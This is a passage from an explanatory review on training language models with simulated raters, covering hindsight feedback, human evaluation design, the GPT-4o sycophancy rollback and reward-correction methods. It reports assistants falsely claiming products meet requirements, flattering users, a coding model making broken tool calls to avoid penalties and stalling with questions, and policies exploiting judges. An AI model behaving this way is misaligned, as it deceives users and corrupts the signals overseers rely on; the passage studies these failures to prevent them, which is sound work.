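El and Zou tested one of their policies with people. They showed 40 recruits pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one after text feedback, and kept the responses of the 38 who passed attention checks. People chose the trained policy's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value implies. It is still decent evidence that the gain in approval was real.

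The survey is not evidence that real customers reward deception. It asked only which description would make someone more likely to buy, and it tested the policy whose misrepresentation hardly changed. Nobody tested the speeches or posts on people. El and Zou point out that real audiences have outside knowledge and may punish an invented claim. Their simulated readers are given biographies, some of them of film characters, and an instruction to be Dorothy from Kansas gives a model little reason to look up a death toll.

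A more lifelike simulated user may not be a better guide to what people approve of. Naous and colleagues found that a simulator trained only to predict ratings gave the most accurate feedback but held the least realistic conversations. Adding written thoughts and reactions to its training made the conversations more realistic but the feedback somewhat less accurate. Simulated users also differ from people in other ways. Those in PRISM-X, for example, were more sycophantic than the assistants they talked to. A developer therefore has to check a simulator's ratings separately from its style.

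Simulated audiences are most useful for experiments that researchers couldn't run on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used simulated participants alongside human studies for this reason. Since no real person would read the output, the researchers could instruct the model to behave more adversarially than was acceptable in the human studies. They could also generate far more conversations. Such experiments can show which tactics a model is able and inclined to use, but measuring how well those tactics work on people still requires human participants.

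If shoppers let AI assistants choose products for them, sellers will compete for the approval of models. El and Zou argue that training on simulated customers would then closely match actual use. But the person who pays for the product would still bear the consequences of the assistant's choice.

### Rating after the consequences

The customer with the television could give a fairer rating after delivery, when they can check whether the set has 8K instead of relying on the assistant's confidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to develop a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model predicts what would happen after the conversation, and the rater sees the prediction before giving a rating.

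Let $z$ stand for what the customer believes after the conversation, $a(z)$ for what they then buy, and $U$ for how well a purchase serves them in a given state of the world $s$. The two kinds of rating are

$$\text{immediate}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,a(z))\big],\qquad \text{hindsight}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,a(z))\big].$$

In the immediate rating, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the assistant has just influenced. In the hindsight rating, $s$ comes from the predictions $P$ of a *world model*, a language model that simulates the outcome without reading the conversation. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but it can't make a given purchase look better by describing it well.

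#### The simulated shop

In the main setting, a shop offered three versions of a product, and the customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant could see a table of prices and features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. Two similar settings involved restaurants and online courses. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and also served as the world model. It talked to assistants from two shops, decided what to buy, and chose which service it preferred. The policies, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, were trained on 10,000 such comparisons per setting with PPO or DPO.

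Because the table lists every feature, the researchers could calculate how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

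With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell. Llama 2 trained with PPO reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true score was −0.71, so most of its customers had bought something unsuitable. Training with DPO gave a somewhat better true score of −0.51. In a typical failure, the assistant told the customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution.

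The researchers then let the customer learn whether the product they bought met the requirement. The true score rose to 0.18 with both methods, and satisfaction fell to about 0.4. When the small policy's own base model served as the world model, its predictions were less accurate, but the true score with PPO still reached 0.12. On general tests of truthfulness and invented facts, the policies trained on hindsight mostly did better than the original model, and those trained on immediate ratings mostly did worse.

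*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later measured indifference to truth in the policies trained on immediate ratings and reported that this training had increased it. The result agrees with the original finding, but it comes from the same models, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear in a new training run.

#### The results with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two DPO-trained versions of Llama 3, in ten scenarios. Each participant chose questions from a short list, read replies generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

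| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing how their purchases turned out, people rated the two assistants about equally. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, these first ratings showed no significant correlation with how well the purchase served the customer. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant, even though the raters were real people. This is the best evidence in these three studies that people can approve of an assistant when they rate it and still get a bad result.

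The stakes were low, however. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and read a message saying whether it was suitable. The check on the simulated customer was also small. Its preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out frequent errors.

#### Consequences that are simulated too

Hindsight feedback corrects only for what the customer learns after the purchase. In one test conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The policy trained on hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. The purchase was a success in hindsight because the racks were adjustable and the customer never found out about the cheaper machine. Its true score was $770/950$, or 0.81. The researchers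 also tried showing the customer the facts about all three products, which would expose this omission. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

The world model can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the policy has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, since they don't depend on what the assistant says. That is true for any given purchase, but the policy still influences which purchase the customer makes. If the world model is too optimistic about a brand, the policy can earn reward by steering customers towards it, just as it could exploit any other consistent error in a rater. In the simulated shop, a table records whether the television has 8K. No such table exists for advice about whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, so the reward would depend on the world model's prediction of what happens next.

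Harm that arrives late is another difficulty. The researchers prove that with $N$ steps of accurate hindsight, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and $\gamma$ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. The error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but it can shrink slowly. If each step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.99, setting $N$ to 12 still allows an error of up to 88% of the largest difference possible. A year of simulated hindsight might therefore reveal little of the harm from advice to take up smoking.

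Rating with hindsight also doesn't change who does the rating. The user who wanted to frighten an elderly relative would rate the assistant even higher after learning that the message had worked, so the developer would have to simulate the relative's rating too and give it more weight than the user's.

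## Testing the trained model with real people and correcting the reward

When training ends, the developer knows that the simulated rater scores the new model higher than the original. Recruiting a few hundred people to find out whether they also prefer the new model can take weeks, so the developer may be tempted to have another LLM judge, perhaps from a different company, compare the two models instead.

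### Why a second judge is not enough

A second judge can't catch errors it shares with the training judge, and such errors are common. For example, judges that weren't used to train Zhou's maths policy also accepted its wrong answers.

A developer could first check the second judge against people, but this would require human verdicts on the trained model's responses, because a judge's error rate can change as training changes the model. Collecting those verdicts is already most of the work of a human test.

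A second judge can still help decide which responses to show people. Pairs that the two judges disagree on are good candidates, as long as people also see a random sample of the pairs that the judges agree on.

### Designing the human test

The basic test is a blind comparison in which people choose between responses from the trained model and the starting model, shown without labels and in random order. The starting model is the right baseline because the training is the only difference between the two. If the developer is choosing between two simulated raters, the test should include a model trained with each. The participants should not be the labellers who supplied the training data, for the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019.

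People should also say whether each response is good enough on its own. The policy that Li and colleagues trained won more comparisons than its starting model but satisfied people less often. A test that recorded only preferences would not have shown this.

With 450 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ±4.6 points. But several comparisons from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes short answers will like them every time. If each person makes $m$ comparisons, and any two from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, a total of $n$ comparisons is worth only

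$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 90 people making five comparisons each, with $\rho=0.2$, that is 250, and the margin grows to ±6.2 points. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking each person for more choices.

#### Requests that should be refused

The developer has to report results separately for requests that people want refused, since these are too rare to affect the overall result much. If they make up 5% of requests, a model that wins 20% of comparisons on them and 60% on the rest still wins 58% overall, which looks like a clear improvement.

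A preference is also the wrong measure when both models comply, because one of them still wins. A better measure is how often each model complies, both with harmful requests and with harmless ones that resemble them, where refusing is the error. Finding no compliance with harmful requests is strong evidence only if the sample is large. If a model refuses all of $n$ harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 requests.

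Reviewers who have read the developer's policy, or people in the likely victim's position, are better judges of whether the assistant should have helped. The people who made the requests should not judge the responses, because they may approve of compliance even when they mean harm.

#### Informed raters and delayed questions

To get ratings closer to what people would endorse, the developer can give raters information they would otherwise have to take on trust, such as the reference answer, the original article or the log of a program's tests. Ideally, only half of the raters get this information. If the trained model wins 62% of comparisons among raters without it and 47% among raters with it, 15 percentage points of its win rate depended on what the raters didn't know. Someone who can't tell which model wrote which response should choose the information, because the choice could otherwise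 favour one model.

Facts are not enough when the outcome is still in the future, but the developer can ask again once the participant knows whether the repaired program kept working or the letter got a reply. When Liang and colleagues did this in their simulated shop, the ratings of two assistants went from nearly equal to more than a point apart.

For a delayed question, each participant should use just one assistant, assigned at random, because someone who has compared two answers side by side can't say which one led to the outcome. Some people won't reply to the delayed question, and those who had a bad experience may be more or less likely to reply than others. The developer should report the reply rate for each assistant, since a large difference would make the delayed ratings hard to compare.

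### An experiment that varied only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested with people whether training with a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant. All the assistants started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and trained with the same algorithm, scoring instructions and pair of LLM judges. Only the simulated user differed. One was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users wrote in WildChat.

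They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic they knew something about and talked for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side in random positions. At each turn they chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants.

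The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of them used in training, checked each reply against a list of criteria. The table shows how often the first-named assistant won, with 95% confidence intervals for the human results.

| Comparison | People | LLM judges on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
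| Trained with role-playing user vs starting model | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) | 55.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs starting model | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) | 63.9% |

Training with the role-playing user made no difference that people could detect. The same judges gave the reward in both cases, so the better result with the fine-tuned user must come from the conversations it produced. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of simulated user matters to real people.

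The LLM judges ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but their scores showed larger gains. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since WildBench covers much more than writing. Even so, a developer with only the WildBench results would have concluded that the role-playing user had helped a little.

#### A cheaper warning sign

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users that were not part of its training, and the judges used in training scored the conversations out of 100.

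| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants looked equally good when tested with the role-playing user. They differed only with the fine-tuned user, and the difference grew as conversations went on. Testing with a different simulated user is therefore an easy way to detect an assistant that has adapted to one partner, but it doesn't replace testing with people. The assistant trained with the role-playing user still scored 12 points above the starting model in the harder test, yet people were evenly split between the two.

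Other ways of improving the role-playing user helped somewhat. Real opening messages raised the trained assistant's win rate over the starting model on WildBench from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personas to the role-play prompt gave 61.3%. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the win rate further, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised it from 68.4% to 75.0%. These results come only from LLM judges, because the human study included just two of the trained assistants.

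#### What the participants were approving

The human test measured whether participants approved of an answer as they read it. One participant liked an answer because bold headings made it easy to follow, while others found the same assistant's answers too long or too literary. A rubric guided participants' explanations and may have drawn their attention to the qualities the researchers had in mind. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so each assistant was often responding to text the other had written.

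Writing tasks contain few facts to get wrong, and the researchers didn't ask later whether anyone had used the text. The human study included no harmful requests, and the data for the fine-tuned user left out conversations flagged as toxic. The 58.1% is good evidence that people found the assistant more pleasant to write with, but the study didn't test whether the same training would make an assistant more willing to help with a scam.

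### Earlier evidence that AI and human feedback perform alike

A 2023 study by Lee and colleagues is often cited in favour of simulated raters. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on existing pairs of responses. One reward model learned from the original human labels and another from labels by a larger PaLM 2 model, so only the source of the labels differed. People then ranked the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

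| Measure, as judged by people | AI labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against starting model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against starting model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless responses | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both trained models wrote longer responses than the starting model, but still beat it after the researchers corrected for length.

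The two kinds of feedback can teach different things even when win rates are equal. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, where the model trained on AI labels did not. The latter was sometimes less fluent. A small blind check of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

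The harmlessness result is the hardest to interpret. Evaluators marked each response as harmless or harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The evaluation did not measure how many of the harmless responses were needless refusals. Pasch later found that LLM judges penalise ethical refusals less than users do, so some of the 12-point advantage may have come from refusing more often.

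The study also didn't test the situations in which simulated raters have since caused the most trouble. Nobody talked with the trained models, and raters didn't learn the consequences of the advice. The main comparison used a fixed reward model rather than a rater whose scores the policy could exploit directly. In a separate experiment, a small PaLM 2 model scored responses during training, and people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. The result supports AI feedback for short, ordinary tasks in which people can see most of what matters. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the standard in areas such as medicine and law.

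### When real users approve of the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's tests.

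The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no figures with this early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

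Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response.

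The A/B test involved real people, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they can do the same in the test. A human test is most useful when it measures something the reward doesn't. The expert testers' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they were independent of the thumbs data.

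OpenAI said afterwards that problems such as sycophancy and deception could block a release even when the A/B results were good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial with users, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. OpenAI's shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

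Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide, because it leaves time for bad advice to have consequences. But a person can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that never disagrees. Neither post reports results from the new approach.

Evidence from another company suggests the problem is not limited to that update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations on Claude.ai in which the assistant could take over people's judgement or choices in a way they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received a thumbs-up more often than average. On artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the responses with more of this potential. The study notes that some users may really want to defer to an assistant, so their approval would not be a mistake. Asking users later whether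 they regret the conversation might help separate these cases from mistaken approval, which a thumbs-up alone can't do.

### Rewards that taught deployed models odd habits

A reward can also go wrong in a way that seems trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

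The habit was most common in responses to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. To find the cause, OpenAI compared the scores of reinforcement learning responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

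This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of these responses also ended up in later fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. A flaw in the reward for one feature therefore spread to the rest of the product, and testing only that feature would have underestimated the problem.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding product to suppress those words. OpenAI didn't say in the post whether an LLM judge produced the reward, although scoring at this scale was almost certainly automatic. The goblin mentions were harmless, but the same process could spread a habit that is harder to notice, such as agreeing too readily.

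Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes two ways a coding assistant exploited flaws in its reward when the company trained it on signals from live use. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call when it expected to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. These rewards came from real users and programs rather than a simulated rater, but the model still found responses that received higher rewards than they should have.

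Developers can also look for such problems after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) proposed using reasoning models to examine how users respond to an assistant and find failures nobody had thought to test for. This can work well when users notice the problem and object, but it is less likely to find a flattering answer that pleased them or a false claim they believed.

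### Updating the reward with fresh feedback

Once people have shown that the reward is wrong, the developer needs to correct it. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that people preferred a policy whose reward model kept learning from fresh comparisons. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to correct the reward using as little expert time as possible. A *proxy* model scored every response during training, and an expert wrote detailed comments on a small number of them.

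The version that works by changing the proxy's prompt has five steps:

1. Sample fresh responses from the current policy, and have the expert comment on and score some of them.
2. Use the comments to write several scoring rubrics for the proxy, and keep those whose scores best match the expert's.
3. Train the policy on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. Have the expert score about 100 new responses.
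5. If the expert's scores have not clearly fallen, continue training. If they have, stop and return to the first step.

The check in the fourth step matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Developers using this method should therefore keep earlier copies of the policy.

In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's comments and scores before the run and again every few hundred steps, whether or not over-optimisation had appeared.

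#### How much performance the updates recovered

Ye and Benton tested two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each task, the same model served as both policy and proxy. They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the starting model's score (0%) and the score after training directly on the expert's verdicts (100%).

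| Reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no updates, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert verdicts | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a small amount of feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

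Updating the rubric helped with the stories but did no better than the original prompt for the research plans. Most of the gain came from the first update, and later rubrics did little to correct the proxy. Fine-tuning worked better on both tasks.

When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Training on comments alone would suit human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to score it out of 100.

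Ye and Benton also explain when a proxy should help at all. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx \eta\;\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the advantage that the proxy gives the response. Take four responses with proxy advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the expert scores them 5, 6, 6 and 7, the average product is 0.7, and the step should help. If the expert scores them 7, 6, 6 and 5, it is −0.7, and the step should do harm.

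A developer can track this agreement during a run, but measuring it cleanly took around a thousand expert verdicts. It was also an imperfect guide, since the expert's scores fell in some later rounds even though the correlation was still positive.

The study's main weakness is that no human expert took part. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the research plans. The experiments therefore show that a weak model can learn a stronger model's judgement efficiently. People may be less consistent and would be slower. The smaller fine-tuning run for the research plans began with 3,000 expert verdicts and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes per plan, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied between runs.

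A simulated user can become outdated in the same way as a reward model. Suh and colleagues point out that as the assistant changes, it can lead conversations into situations that were absent from the real data used to fine-tune their simulated user. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones, or occasionally collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulated user. So far they have started simulated conversations only from real opening messages.

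### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose that each model's error has a part $s$ that they all share and a part $u$ of its own. If the separate parts are independent and equally variable, averaging $K$ models leaves an error with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(s)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{K}.$$

Averaging several models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the errors they share, such as a bias toward confident answers. If the shared and model-specific errors each have a variance of 1, a single model's total error has a variance of 2. Averaging four models lowers it to 1.25, and no number of models can lower it below 1.

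*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the optimistic half of this argument. It proves that if a proxy's scores are close enough to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward, and it uses this result to explain why averaging helps. How much averaging helps in practice depends on how different the models' errors are. Two early papers cited in *HARVE* (2026) summarize this fairly in their titles. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

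*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the limit of using several model judges. Four small models from different developers judged whether solutions to school maths problems were right, and the reward was the average log-probability of their "Yes" answers. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

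A developer can use the lowest score in the group instead of the average, so that a low score from one model is enough to penalise a bad response. This reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and it fails if the policy learns to produce responses that every member scores highly, as Zhou's did with a panel of three. Ensembles also take more computation to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes, although some designs reduce this by sharing most of the network between members. They are worth trying when reward models disagree about the policy's best-scoring responses. If the models agree with each other but people disagree with them, adding another similar model will not help much.

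### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A few hundred human verdicts can correct a judge's average score. Suppose a judge marks 90% of 10,000 responses as satisfactory. People then review a random 400 of them. The judge passed 88% of the 400, but people pass only 76%. The judge was 12 points too generous on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 78%. In general,

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k-j_k),$$

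where $j$ is the judge's verdict, $h$ is the human one, $N$ is the number of responses the judge scored, and $n$ is the number that people also reviewed.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge is right. If the judge wrongly passed 14% of the sample and wrongly failed 2%, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±3.8 points, compared with about ±4.2 from the 400 human verdicts alone. A judge that disagrees with people this often adds little precision, even with 10,000 verdicts, but the correction still removes its bias.

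The sample must come from the trained model. Zhou's maths judge shows what happens otherwise. Before training, it accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If it later passes a share $q$ of the answers, a developer who relied on those old rates would estimate the share of right answers as

$$\frac{q-0.65}{0.96-0.65}.$$

After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, so this formula gives about 94%. The true figure was about 20%. The formula's estimate was too high because the judge by then accepted more than nine in ten wrong answers.

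#### From a corrected average to a corrected reward

Subtracting 12 points from every score corrects the average but doesn't change the training, because GRPO's advantages stay the same. So the correction has to differ between kinds of response.

One way to correct the reward is to group the human-rated responses by kind and calculate the average difference between the human and simulated rater's scores for each group. In the four-cell example, the simulated rater gave 8 to harmful compliance and 2 to a justified refusal. If people would give 2 and 8, the developer subtracts six points from the score for harmful compliance and adds six to the score for justified refusal. With 25 responses in a group and a standard deviation of 3 points in the differences, the correction has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. That is precise enough to reverse a six-point error but not to decide between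 responses with nearly equal scores. The method also needs a reliable way to identify each kind of response during training. OpenAI's rule-based rewards have a similar form, with weights fitted to ranked examples.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses human labels differently, to train a *probe*. This is a small classifier that predicts which of two answers people preferred, based on a judge's internal activations as the judge compares them. The judge doesn't change, but the developer needs access to its internals, which rules out most commercial models.

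On a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 open judges agreed with people only 46% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both answer orders. The probe agreed 85% of the time, but much of this comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer gets 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 69%, compared with 51% with shuffled labels.

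The probe helped much less on datasets closer to harmful compliance. On PKU-Safe, a safety dataset, accuracy rose from 61% to 65%. On Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe scored 56%, slightly below the 58% that the judges reached when the researchers averaged both orders. Probes seem most useful when form skews a judge's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probe to flag verdicts likely to be wrong and to produce better labels for DPO. A developer who used the probe as an online reward would still have to check whether the policy learned to exploit it.

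### From symptom to action

The table matches actions to what a developer might see in a human test or during a run. The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each action.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises, but people prefer the trained model no more than the starting one | The simulated user is too predictable and cooperative | Train with a simulated user fine-tuned on real users' messages | Yes, with 283 people on writing tasks (Suh and colleagues) |
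| The model wins more comparisons but gives fewer satisfactory answers | The judge rewards detail without checking accuracy | Give the judge reference answers | Yes, with human annotators, alongside other changes (Li and colleagues) |
| Ratings are high at first and fall once people know the outcome | Raters judge before the consequences | Have the rater see a simulated outcome first | Yes, with 200 people making imaginary purchases (Liang and colleagues) |
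| The model helps with requests it should refuse, or refuses harmless ones | The reward lacks clear examples of good and bad refusals | Add rule-based rewards | Yes, with researchers checking responses by hand (Mu and colleagues) |
| Refusals cluster in one subject | The judge wrongly rejects answers of that kind | Correct the verdicts for that subject and retrain | Partly, on trivia questions only (Yue and Vance) |
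| The proxy's score rises while fresh expert scores fall | The policy has moved beyond what the proxy learned | Stop, collect written feedback and update the proxy | Yes, but with a language model as the expert (Ye and Benton) |
| Reward models disagree about the highest-scoring responses | Each model has errors of its own | Average several models | Yes; training still over-optimised in the end (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) |
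| People find the judge too generous to one kind of response | The judge has a consistent bias | Correct its score for that kind, using a fresh human sample | No; the correction above rests on arithmetic |
| An odd word or habit spreads | One part of the reward favours it | Compare scores with and without it on the same task, then remove that part of the reward | Used in practice by OpenAI, without a controlled test |
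| Users approve, but expert testers are uneasy | The reward and the user test both measure short-term approval | Delay the release and test for the suspected problem directly | Adopted by OpenAI, with no published results |
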